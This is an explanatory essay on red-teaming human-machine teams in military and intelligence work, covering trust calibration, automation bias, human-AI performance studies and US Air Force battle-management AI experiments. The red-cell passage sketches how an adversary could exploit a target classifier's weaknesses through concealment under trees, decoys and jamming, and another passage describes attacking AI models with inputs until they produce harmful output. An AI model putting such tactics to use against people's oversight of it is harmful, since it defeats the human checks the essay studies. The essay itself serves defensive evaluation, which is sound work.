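# Red-teaming human-machine teams in defence and intelligence

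## What is a human-machine team, and what does red-teaming one mean?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies increasingly pair people with autonomous vehicles and with software that sorts, labels or recommends. Red-teaming such a pair means deliberately and independently looking for ways it can fail, either by challenging the assumptions behind it or by acting as its adversary. The red team examines what the person and the machine achieve together.

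Suppose an operator is watching video from a drone. A classifier, a program that assigns each object in the picture to a category, draws a box around a truck and wrongly labels it a rocket launcher. The classifier has been right all morning, trees hide half of the truck, and the operator has four more boxes to clear, so the operator presses "approve" and the label goes to the people who plan strikes. The truck is now on the target list, even though the operator followed the procedure and the software performed within its specification, which allowed for some mislabelled vehicles.

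### Three conditions for a team

*Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) sets three conditions for a human-machine team: the human and the machine must pursue the same goal, both must affect the current state of the problem, and they must coordinate their actions. The paper is a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US non-profit research body that works for the Pentagon. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office uses the same conditions in its April 2024 test framework. A machine that fails any of them is a tool, which, in the briefing's terms, handles inputs and not goals, needs direct instruction before it acts, and completes only the functions assigned to it.

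"Goal" here describes how a machine works and doesn't imply that it wants anything. A drone told to "find survivors" that works out its own search pattern has a goal in this sense, but a camera does not. Wojton and colleagues give the example of a drone that flies over a collapsed building and alerts a ground robot when it finds a survivor. The robot then pulls the survivor out and brings them to a human medic. What each one does next depends on what the others have done. If a soldier searched the north half of the site and a robot searched the south half without exchanging information, they would share a goal and both would change the situation, but they would not be a team.

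The same conditions sort familiar military equipment:

| Equipment | Same goal? | Affects the situation? | Coordinates? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal sight | No, it shows whatever the soldier points it at | No | No | Tool |
| Autopilot | No, it holds the heading and altitude that the pilot sets | Yes | No | Tool |
| Load-carrying robot that follows a soldier | No, it follows | Yes | One way only | Tool |
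| Classifier that labels video | Arguable | Yes, because its labels steer the operator's attention | Only if it also reorders the work or responds to corrections | Borderline |
| Autonomous wingman aircraft | Yes, within the mission that the pilot gives it | Yes | Yes | Team |

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) draw the contrast between the autopilot and the wingman in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*. A pilot sets an autopilot much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift. The same pilot would recoil from a dangerous mission in which a drone replaced a trusted human wingman, because the pilot would have to give up control and believe that the drone would help when it mattered. Lyons and colleagues connect this to the difference between automation, which does a narrow job in ways its designers fixed beforehand, and autonomy, which can respond to situations its designers did not foresee and has some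 authority to direct its own actions. They concede that the distinction depends partly on the human observer. Several air forces are now developing such aircraft under the name "loyal wingman". In *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, Nurkin and Siegel (2023) describe one pilot directing a handful of relatively cheap uncrewed aircraft that fly ahead to scout, jam, strike or draw fire.

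The definition of a human-machine team should include decision aids such as the classifier. This is the hard case, because on a strict reading the classifier is a tool and the operator who approved the wrong label just used it badly. Nurkin and Siegel want the Pentagon to widen its definition to include software that has no physical form. They point to Project Maven, a US programme whose algorithms detect, tag and trace objects in imagery so that analysts can choose where to look. Michael Rayo, a cognitive systems engineering researcher at Ohio State University, gave a good reason for the wider reading in *Tools or Teammates?*, an online discussion among human-factors researchers opened by McCarthy (2023). He argued that a machine that takes in data and presents a conclusion affects the thinking of the person who reads it, and that calling the machine a tool hides that effect. A red team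 has good reason to agree, because the label shaped what the operator looked at and for how long, whatever the classifier is called.

Some authors use "human-autonomy team" as a synonym for "human-machine team". *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for pairings in which the machine has a high degree of autonomy.

### Where the person stands in the loop

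Military writers also sort these pairings by how much control a person keeps over each action. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for approval before it does anything of consequence, as the classifier does. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself, but a person watches and can step in. A warship's close-in gun works this way in automatic mode, firing at incoming missiles unless a watchkeeper stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the machine starts. One example is a loitering munition that circles after launch, searches for radar signals and dives on a transmitter it finds.

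These labels describe who can permit or stop an action, but not who did the thinking that led to it. The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is more useful for that. US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised this description of decision-making, which is now common in military writing. In the case of the truck, the drone's camera observes, and the classifier does much of the orienting when it labels a shape under some trees a "rocket launcher". The operator decides, and the strike planners act.

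So the operator enters the loop only at the third stage, after software has already interpreted the situation. To catch the error, the operator would have to go back to the video and orient again from scratch. That takes time, and saving time was a major reason for buying the classifier. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) identifies military uses of AI as the most difficult for related reasons: time is usually very short, decisions are often about life and death, and soldiers may have little chance to seek outside information or help.

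### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's belief that they can depend on a system in an uncertain or risky situation. Reliance is whether they actually use or accept what the system produces. The two often go together, but a hurried operator may approve a label they doubt, and a confident one may still check because the rules require it. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment with software that planned routes for a drone. When the software displayed the reasons for a proposed route change, participants complied twice as often, and an earlier correlation between their trust and their compliance disappeared. Operators' reported trust is thus a poor guide to what they will do.

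Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the system. Suppose the classifier labels 95 of every 100 vehicles correctly in open desert and 70 of every 100 in woodland. An operator who approves every label lets through 5 errors per 100 vehicles in the desert and 30 in woodland. The operator trusts the classifier equally in both places, although it is less trustworthy in woodland.

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its performance in the current conditions warrants. If 70 of 100 labels are correct in woodland, an operator with calibrated trust knows that trees cause errors and checks the labels there. Rejecting 30 labels at random would discard mostly correct ones. Over-trust means relying on the system more than its performance warrants. Automation complacency (checking a machine too little because it has usually been right) and automation bias (using its advice instead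 of looking for evidence oneself) both contribute to over-trust.

Wood draws on work by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people's everyday words for trust fall into two groups. Performance trust concerns whether someone or something is reliable and capable, and moral trust concerns whether they are sincere and ethical. A targeting system that dependably finds and hits enemy vehicles but never takes account of nearby civilians would earn performance trust for striking and no moral trust. Another system might strike less reliably because its designers built in restraint. Calling either system simply "more trustworthy" would hide this trade-off. Wood adds that the mission matters as much as the machine. A highly lethal drone may suit a regular unit at war with an equal opponent, while a peacekeeping force has good reason to find the same drone untrustworthy.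 A red team therefore has to specify the task and the conditions before it can judge whether anyone relies on a machine too much.

### Three practices that share the name

"Red-teaming" covers at least three kinds of work, and people who use the word often have only one of them in mind.

In staff work, red teaming means challenging the reasoning behind a plan or an assessment. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines it as the independent use of structured, creative and critical thinking techniques to help someone make a better-informed decision or a more robust product. The handbook cites the Chilcot Inquiry into the Iraq war, which found that officials had presented the intelligence on weapons of mass destruction with unjustified certainty, and suggests that such a challenge could have produced sounder analysis. *A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming*,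 from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, also links the practice to human biases and mental shortcuts.

When the target is a human-machine team, this kind of red team challenges the staff's beliefs about the pairing. The most common belief is probably that the operator will catch the machine's mistakes. The red team asks what supports that belief, including how many labels the operator has to clear an hour, what they can see apart from the label, whether anyone has ever overruled the classifier, and what happened to them afterwards. These questions can expose a weak arrangement before anyone has built a scenario to test it.

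The current British edition moves away from formal red teams, which take time and people to set up, and towards a "red team mindset", in which staff apply quick techniques to their own daily work. This suits staff under time pressure, but an office that has chosen a machine and trained its operators is badly placed to doubt either, so independence matters. The UK Ministry of Defence itself advises that a separate team conduct the longer exercises.

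*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the older practice of playing the enemy to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for its opponent. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. British doctrine calls a group that takes on an adversary's viewpoint a red cell, and warns that people often confuse red cells with red teams.

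A red cell examines how an opponent could deliberately exploit the weaknesses of a human-machine team and choose when to do so. The opponent can do this without breaking into the software. An adversary who knows that trees confuse the classifier can park large numbers of trucks under trees on the day when the operator is busiest. Decoys can set off repeated false alarms until the operator stops looking closely. Jamming can cut the video but leave the labels on the screen.

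In its newest sense, red-teaming means attacking an AI model. Majumdar and colleagues' working definition is structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation. Testers try inputs until the model produces something wrong or harmful. Majumdar and colleagues complain that this work concentrates on the model and neglects how models, users and their surroundings interact. They want red teams to ask, while a system is still being designed, how its users might come to rely on it too much.

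Model testing is still useful for studying the operator and model together, because it supplies wrong outputs that the testers understand. Exercise staff can show one of these to an operator as a seeded error, a known mistake planted on purpose, and see whether the operator notices. For example, an attack on the model can show that it can mistake a truck under trees for a launcher, but an exercise is needed to find out whether an operator would catch the mistake.

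### The dispute over "teammate"

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, traces the disagreement over whether a machine can be a teammate to the early 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider wrote in 1960 of a "man-computer symbiosis", in which the computer is something like a colleague. In 1962, Douglas Engelbart wrote of augmenting human intellect, with the computer as an instrument under human control. The essays in *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025) show that researchers still disagree.

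Nancy Cooke, a professor at Arizona State University who studies how teams think, defended the word "teammate" in the discussion that McCarthy began. She used it in its technical sense, meaning a member of a group whose members depend on one another, work toward a common goal and have different roles. A machine teammate in this sense need not be like a human or be in charge, and Cooke suggested thinking of machine teammates as members of another species. Designers who accept the word can draw on decades of research into how human teams form, communicate and measure their work. Christopher Miller, the chief scientist of a research company, added that users already treat complex machines as social beings, so researchers should at least permit the idea.

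Miller's point can also support the critics, who worry that users readily treat machines as social beings. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist and the best-known of these critics, asks in *The case against tomorrow's robots looking like people*, a book excerpt, whether designers can live up to the image of a perfect teammate or whether users will be misled and disappointed. Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington told Communications of the ACM, for *Can AI Make the Team*, that calling AI a "partner" anthropomorphises it and is a mistake. Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, object that collaboration assumes parties of similar status, and that respect for human dignity may require a sharp line between real peers and "faux" ones.

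Interviews give some support to the critics' worry about responsibility. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), a study of designers and developers who work with language models, one participant said that once the model feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Participants also found the teammate framing productive for brainstorming and early design, as long as the final judgement clearly stayed with a person, but those tasks are very different from approving a target. Blurred responsibility may also make over-trust worse. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) cites evidence that people show less automation bias when someone holds them accountable for their decisions.

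There is less evidence on the effect of the word "teammate" itself. *What's in a Name?* (2026) combined a survey of 751 employees who use AI at work with two experiments based on written scenarios. People attributed more of a mind to an AI "teammate" than to AI in a less collaborative role. Employees who already saw their AI as a teammate were also more willing to accept it. But when the researchers assigned the label, it lowered some measures of acceptance after they controlled for how much of a mind people perceived in the AI. These results support the critics' claim that the word changes how people see a machine. Because the studies measured attitudes and not missed errors, they don't show whether the word makes operators check less.

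Wood takes a middle position and, like Cooke, uses an animal analogy. Wood argues that people who work with opaque military AI should begin as "handlers", roughly as a soldier handles a dog, and remain responsible for what happens. Wood expects the relationship to grow into real collaboration later. Stephen Gilbert of Iowa State University, another participant in the 2023 discussion, doubts that the labels help much. Gilbert thinks the user's mental model matters more, meaning their working idea of what the machine can do for them and to them. A red team can examine that model directly by asking an operator to predict where the classifier will go wrong before showing them the truck under the trees.

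## Why is testing the machine alone not enough?

A machine's test score measures how often its output is right. A human-machine team's results also depend on which outputs the person accepts or overrules, so two teams can use equally accurate machines and get very different results.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment with three classification tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time in each, and the interface and the pool of participants stayed the same. On two of the tasks the scores were:

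| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Adding a person to the AI lowered accuracy by four percentage points on the reviews and raised it by seventeen on the birds. Nobody could have predicted either change from the AI's 73% accuracy on its own. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. People judging reviews by themselves were right only 55% of the time, so they had little basis for judging who was right when they disagreed with the AI.

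Testing the person alone as well helps, but the two scores still don't reliably predict how the pair will perform together. *ChatBench* (2025) compared users alone, language models alone, and users working with the models. Its researchers then used the two solo scores to predict the joint score on each question. The correlation was 0.55 when users first answered by themselves and 0.63 when they went straight to the model, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

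People's beliefs about a teammate may matter too. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert secretly operated what the other members took to be an AI. Those teams still did worse than all-human teams, and the gap grew as the task became harder.

### Complementarity

Complementarity means that a pair does better than either member does alone. The pairs in the bird task achieved it, scoring 90% when the members alone scored 81% and 73%. The pairs in the review task beat people working alone but fell short of complementarity, because they would have scored higher by accepting every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues call complementarity "human-AI synergy" and use "human augmentation" for the lower standard of beating the person alone.

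A supplier can honestly report that operators improve with its software even if the software would have done better without them. Armed forces often can't remove the operator, because law or policy requires a person to approve the use of force. Augmentation, meaning that operators do better with the tool than without it, is then a fair test of whether the tool is worth having. Comparing the pair with the machine alone is still useful, because it shows whether the operator works as a safeguard. If the operator has the final say and the pair scores below the machine alone, the operator is overturning correct outputs more often than wrong ones.

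### What the laboratory experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments that reported scores for the person, the machine and the pair. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers, which contained 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and yielded 370 comparisons. They expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, the pairs did slightly worse than the better of person and machine (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but showed a medium to large gain over the person alone (g = +0.64).

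The averages hide large differences between tasks. On decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, pairs did worse than the better partner alone (−0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did better (+0.19). With only 34 comparisons that gain could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Relative skill mattered more. Pairs outperformed both partners when the person was better than the machine (+0.46), but did much worse than the machine alone when the machine was better (−0.54).

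Military uses tend to fall into the categories where human-machine teams showed losses. Approving a target label is a decision task. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as the operator in the truck example does. As machines improve, they will also be the stronger member of more pairs, and the losses were largest in such pairs.

Two later papers question how much weight to give the average loss. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the experiments underestimate what pairs can achieve because they neglect how people learn. It also notes that complementarity is well documented when researchers collect human and machine judgements independently and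 combine them statistically. That suggests people have something to add, and that much of it is lost when they work with the machine's answer in view.

The original team has since repeated its analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find, read and code studies from 420 papers, few of which were in the earlier set. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but the researchers treat this as something to test in new experiments, not as proof of cause.

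Two largely separate sets of studies support the same conclusion. However, the same people analysed both sets, and their checks on the AI agents covered only 30 papers at each stage. The 2026 analysis excludes simple classifiers, so the 2024 figures are probably a better guide for software that labels imagery.

### How far the results carry over to soldiers

The participants in the 2024 sample included doctors, students and people who do small paid tasks online. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks and arrangements researchers choose may not resemble practical use. Their method also leaves out any task that a person or a machine can't do alone. Some of the best military arguments for teaming involve tasks of this kind, such as one operator covering more video feeds than anyone could watch unaided.

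*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave an aircraft identification task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared their results with those of 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether a plane was friendly. They then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to either an algorithm or a human analyst, and described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing.

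Cadets changed their answers roughly 40% less often than the public did. They were also nearly twice as likely to change them for a well-tested source as for one still in testing, while the public responded to both almost equally. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets have better-calibrated trust, and suggest that military education may be the reason.

Another possible reason is that the cadets had better grounds for keeping their first answer, since they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds and the public only 52%. The public survey also dates from 2022 and the cadets' from 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. Ten quick trials are probably too few for anyone to become complacent, which in the truck example took a whole morning of correct labels. The study is a reason not to assume that soldiers defer to machines as readily as civilians do, but it can't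 give the error rate of a particular unit with a particular tool.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tried out AI aids with the people who would use them. In the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, software teams from industry and the military spend two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The 2025 events covered how these managers work out which actions are possible and permissible, match a weapon to a target, and plan a full course of action.

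The official accounts of these events are Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), and Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. They give these results:

| Event | Comparison | Speed | Options | Errors |
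|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Crews without tools, then with tools in similar scenarios | Decisions seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions | Machine errors on par with human errors |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Human-only against human-machine performance | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | 30 times as many | Software accuracy on par with humans |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Human plans against machine plans | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | No count given | 97% of the best tool's plans viable, against 48% of human plans |

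The speed gains are too large to dismiss, but their exact size depends on what one counts. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold speed-up for DASH 2 from a general's description of AI producing ten plans in about eight seconds, while humans produced three in 16 minutes. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the DASH series, put the figure at 16-fold, according to Collins (2026) in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*. In DASH 1, the crews used the tools only in the second phase, so practice may account for part of their improvement.

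The error figures mostly describe the machine. In DASH 3, 97% of the best tool's plans were sound. The account doesn't report how many of the plans that operators chose with the tool's help were sound, or how the other teams' tools did. That score also doesn't show how the crew would handle the remaining 3%.

The number of options also creates a problem. In DASH 2, two suppliers' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The Department of War also mentions an algorithm whose recommendations were 70% valid before a possible fix. A tool with that output and that error rate would produce about 90 invalid options per problem. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that the mistakes were subtle, such as not choosing the right sensor for the weather. A battle manager in a hurry could easily miss such mistakes.

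The published accounts report no test of over-reliance, no seeded errors, and no count of the bad recommendations that operators accepted or caught. Researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing did collect data on workload and teaming in DASH 2, so relevant evidence may exist. For DASH 3, Henley reports that operators' trust rose as they used the tools, and presents this as progress. One lieutenant called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. A red team would want to know how often crews found and fixed what was wrong or missing in those outputs.

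A larger event in May 2026, called MASH, combined tools from the first three. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that the operators also acted as expert evaluators, stress-testing the AI's decision logic and passing its limitations to developers sitting behind them. This is the closest the series has come to red-teaming, but its target was the software. An operator assigned to find faults will probably check more carefully than one running a battle. One captain said a team could complete five or six taskings in the time one had taken. The Air Force published no error rates, and DefenseScoop reported afterwards that analysis of the data was still under way.

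Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* again describes baseline runs and runs with suppliers' tools, this time for a later DASH, and again gives no error figures. The scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during a run, which would be a natural place to check whether operators notice a tool still applying the old rules.

The Air Force will need such checks more if it carries out its plans. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund describes a more advanced arrangement in which the computer makes all the recommendations and puts them in order, and the person makes only some final decisions.

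### Testing how machine and operator fit together

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, argue that official testing has been too narrow. It has measured the performance and reliability of the technical artefact but neglected how the artefact fits with its operators, which may itself change performance. Designers can choose how to divide work and control between the operator and the machine, a division that Singh and Szajnfarber call the system's architecture. In their example, a car that drifts out of its lane can either warn the driver or steer itself back, and the driver has a different job in each case.

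Singh and Szajnfarber tested the idea in a computer simulation of a vehicle crossing a minefield. A drone scans the road ahead, a person or an AI classifies it as clear or not, and one of them picks the route. The AI is faster, but its accuracy varies a lot with the terrain, while the person is slower and steadier. In one version, the two split the classification by terrain. In another, the person must approve the AI's classifications, and in a third, the AI overrules the person when it is clearly more confident. They measured crossing time, mines hit and classification errors.

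Changing only the person's role significantly changed the results, even though the AI's technical performance stayed the same. Results for mixed systems did not always fall between the human-only and AI-only results, so testing only those two would not have shown how well or badly the combinations could perform. Enlarging the map while keeping the same density of mines also changed how some of the arrangements compared.

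The operators in this simulation were rules in a program. For example, the simulated approver demands less confidence from the AI after each correct decision and 20% more after the vehicle hits a mine. This plausibly represents growing complacency and sudden distrust, but Singh and Szajnfarber chose the numbers. Their results show that the arrangement can matter a great deal even when the machine stays the same, but finding out which arrangement suits real soldiers requires testing with them.

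### When a machine-only test is enough

The best argument for relying on machine scores is that tests with people are slow, expensive and noisy. A trial that compares two separate groups needs about 300 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the −0.23 that Vaccaro and colleagues found. Few test units could borrow 600 qualified battle managers, and the supplier might well change the software before the trial finished. Testing the same people with and without the tool requires fewer of them, but it introduces practice effects, which make the DASH 1 results harder to interpret.

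*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) accepts much of this and proposes three tiers of testing. Developers would screen basic capability with cheap standalone tests, improve a design quickly with surrogates for human teams, and use real participants when a system nears deployment or when they need a baseline for a new field. Singh and Szajnfarber's minefield would belong in the middle tier.

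Testing the machine alone is enough when no result from the operators could change the decision. If a classifier misses most vehicles in woodland, testers can reject it without recruiting operators, and a developer can usually choose between two early versions by their scores. A machine-only test can also be enough when nobody can intervene, as with the loitering munition after launch, although the decision to launch it still needs a test with people. When the case for fielding a system relies on a person's approval, testers also have to check how well that person judges what to approve. This can take few extra resources. The DASH events already bring operators, tools and realistic scenarios together for two weeks, so testers could plant a few errors among the recommendations and count how many the operators catch.

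## Why do people over-trust machines and stop checking them?

An operator may let a planted error through because they believed the machine too readily (over-trust), looked too briefly at its output (automation complacency), or used its answer in place of their own judgement (automation bias). Researchers often conflate the three. For example, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on AI aids more than their reliability warrants, which many others would call over-trust.

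Over-trust, complacency and automation bias could each lead an operator to put a truck on the target list after a classifier labels it a launcher. An over-trusting operator thinks the classifier is as accurate in woodland as in the desert. A complacent operator approves the label after a glance at the video because the last fifty labels were right. An operator with automation bias may study the video closely, but looks only for features that fit a launcher and never considers what else the shape could be.

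People can over-trust a machine even when they are paying attention. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites the UK Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People believed the software despite substantial evidence that it was wrong. Lack of time can't explain the mistake, because prosecutions take months.

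People can also check too little without over-trusting the machine. An operator with three other jobs may know that the classifier is less reliable for objects under trees, and still approve its label because they don't have time to check it. The log would look the same as an over-trusting operator's, but explaining the classifier's limits wouldn't help an operator who already knows them. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" for a similar reason. They argue that several mechanisms produce behaviour that looks over-reliant, and that the usual responses, training and new procedures, don't address all of them.

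### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita define an error of omission as failing to act because the automation gave no alert, and an error of commission as following the automation's wrong directions.

Approving the label on the truck is an error of commission. If the classifier draws no box around a real launcher under the next clump of trees, an operator who looks only at the boxes will miss it, which is an error of omission. Such errors are harder to find afterwards because the operator approved nothing, so the log has no entry to review.

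*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who didn't. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with the aid. The aid monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions, and it was very reliable but not perfect. The students without it, who relied on their instruments alone, did better, and Aviation Today reports that their response rate was far higher.

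The aid was supposed to reduce human error, but its users apparently relied on it instead of scanning the instruments themselves, so they missed problems it failed to flag. The effect would probably differ in size in a cockpit or an operations room, because the participants were students and an experimenter has to make an aid fail often enough to count the failures. The harm a similar aid does in service depends on how often it fails there.

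### Why checking declines

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a PC-based flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either high or low, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

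After about 20 minutes of monitoring alongside other work, participants with the constant routine had become complacent and were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with the variable one. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, also found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. A red team that asks operators to only watch the classifier for ten minutes will therefore probably find no complacency, even in a unit where it is common.

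Jon McNeill, then the president of Tesla, tried the company's Autopilot driving software in 2016. In an email that Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote, he admitted to missing motorway exits while "immersed in emails or calls", though he knew this was not a recommended use. Within weeks, another driver died in a collision after Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. That driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts.

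Whether people relax seems to depend on how steadily a machine performs as well as how accurate it is. Parasuraman and colleagues' constant condition included a routine that was steadily poor. Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera which found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Planting a burst of obvious mistakes in an exercise makes the machine's reliability variable, and so may make operators more alert than they would be on an ordinary day.

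Rare failures are also hard to watch for. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, recalls that Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to get vigilance at the right moment from crews whose work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley (2017) answers in *Patriot Wars* that people who monitor automation can't realistically be expected to stay highly vigilant for long. Staying vigilant is hard mental work, and long periods of successful operation lead people to skip checks they would otherwise make.

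Infrequent checking can also reinforce itself. An operator who doesn't check a wrong label usually never learns that it was wrong and remembers it as correct, so the classifier seems more accurate the less the operator checks.

Operators may also feel that responsibility has moved to the machine. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied this with pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which present flight information on electronic displays. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it against other cues, and they made fewer errors. However, when the researchers tried to make pilots accountable, performance didn't change significantly. The researchers found the link only in an analysis after the fact, so careful pilots may be more likely both to check and to feel accountable. This weakens the case for reducing automation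 bias by holding people accountable, though RAND's evidence appears to support that approach.

The same pilots sometimes "remembered" cues that had never appeared, because they expected to see them. An operator who says in a debrief that the video clearly showed a launcher may be sincere but wrong, so exercise staff need a record of what was on the screen.

### When not checking is reasonable

Operators' decisions to skip some checks can be reasonable, because checking takes time and effort. A check is worth making only if the loss it prevents on average outweighs that effort. This average is the chance that the output is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the check reveals the error and by the loss if the error gets through. As a machine improves, its outputs are less likely to be wrong, and at some point a sensible person stops checking every one.

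Suppose checking one of the classifier's labels properly against the video takes 30 seconds, and such checks catch 80% of wrong labels. Checking 100 labels then takes 50 minutes. In the desert, where 5 labels in 100 are wrong, those 50 minutes catch 4 errors, or one every 12.5 minutes. In woodland, where 30 in 100 are wrong, they catch 24, or one about every two minutes. An operator who skips checks in the desert to make time for woodland is using their attention well, though a supervisor who looked only at the desert might call them complacent.

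This defence relies on the operator knowing *p* for the case in front of them. An operator who learned how the classifier performs in the desert will underestimate *p* when the drone reaches the trees. An opponent can also raise *p* by parking trucks where the classifier fails.

The sum also depends on who does it. The operator bears *c*, in time and perhaps in complaints from people waiting for the labels, while the people in the truck bear most of *L*. An operator who weighs only *c* and their own share of *L* will check less often than everyone else would want. A similar problem arises when an armed force approves an imperfect classifier on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes. If each operator then sensibly decides that most labels don't need a check, the force loses the safeguard on which it based its approval.

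### Whether experience with AI helps

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because they know enough to be impressed but don't yet know its limits. They tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants did the aircraft identification exercise that the West Point cadets later took. The researchers combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index.

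In their model, a person at the bottom of the index has a 20% chance of changing their answer after seeing the AI's advice. That chance rises to 25% around the middle and falls to 16% at the top. People's own skill at the task also mattered. Those who got none of the five practice rounds right changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores.

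The curve is weaker evidence about automation bias than the paper's title suggests. It includes every changed answer, even changes from wrong to right, so people in the middle of the index may just have been more open to advice. For the knowledge component, the top of the curve is also uncertain, because only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. Another result does fit the theory. Among people who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a unit that has just had its first briefing on a tool may rely on it more than a unit that has had none.

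Kahn and colleagues' 2026 study of the cadets counted wrong decisions directly. Cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, and comparable members of the public in 9.0%. Those trials include ones where the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, the researchers' model estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The model also adjusts for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, so the cadets' greater skill at identifying aircraft probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Military training might, but so might the three years between the two surveys. AI background made no significant difference, but that doesn't refute Horowitz and Kahn's curve, because the model appears to have tested only for a steady rise or fall.

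The experiment could detect only errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice. Participants always received advice before they could revise an answer, so the researchers couldn't test whether anyone would miss something because the AI gave no alert. Cadets who resist bad advice in a ten-round exercise might still, at the end of a shift, miss a launcher that the AI failed to label.

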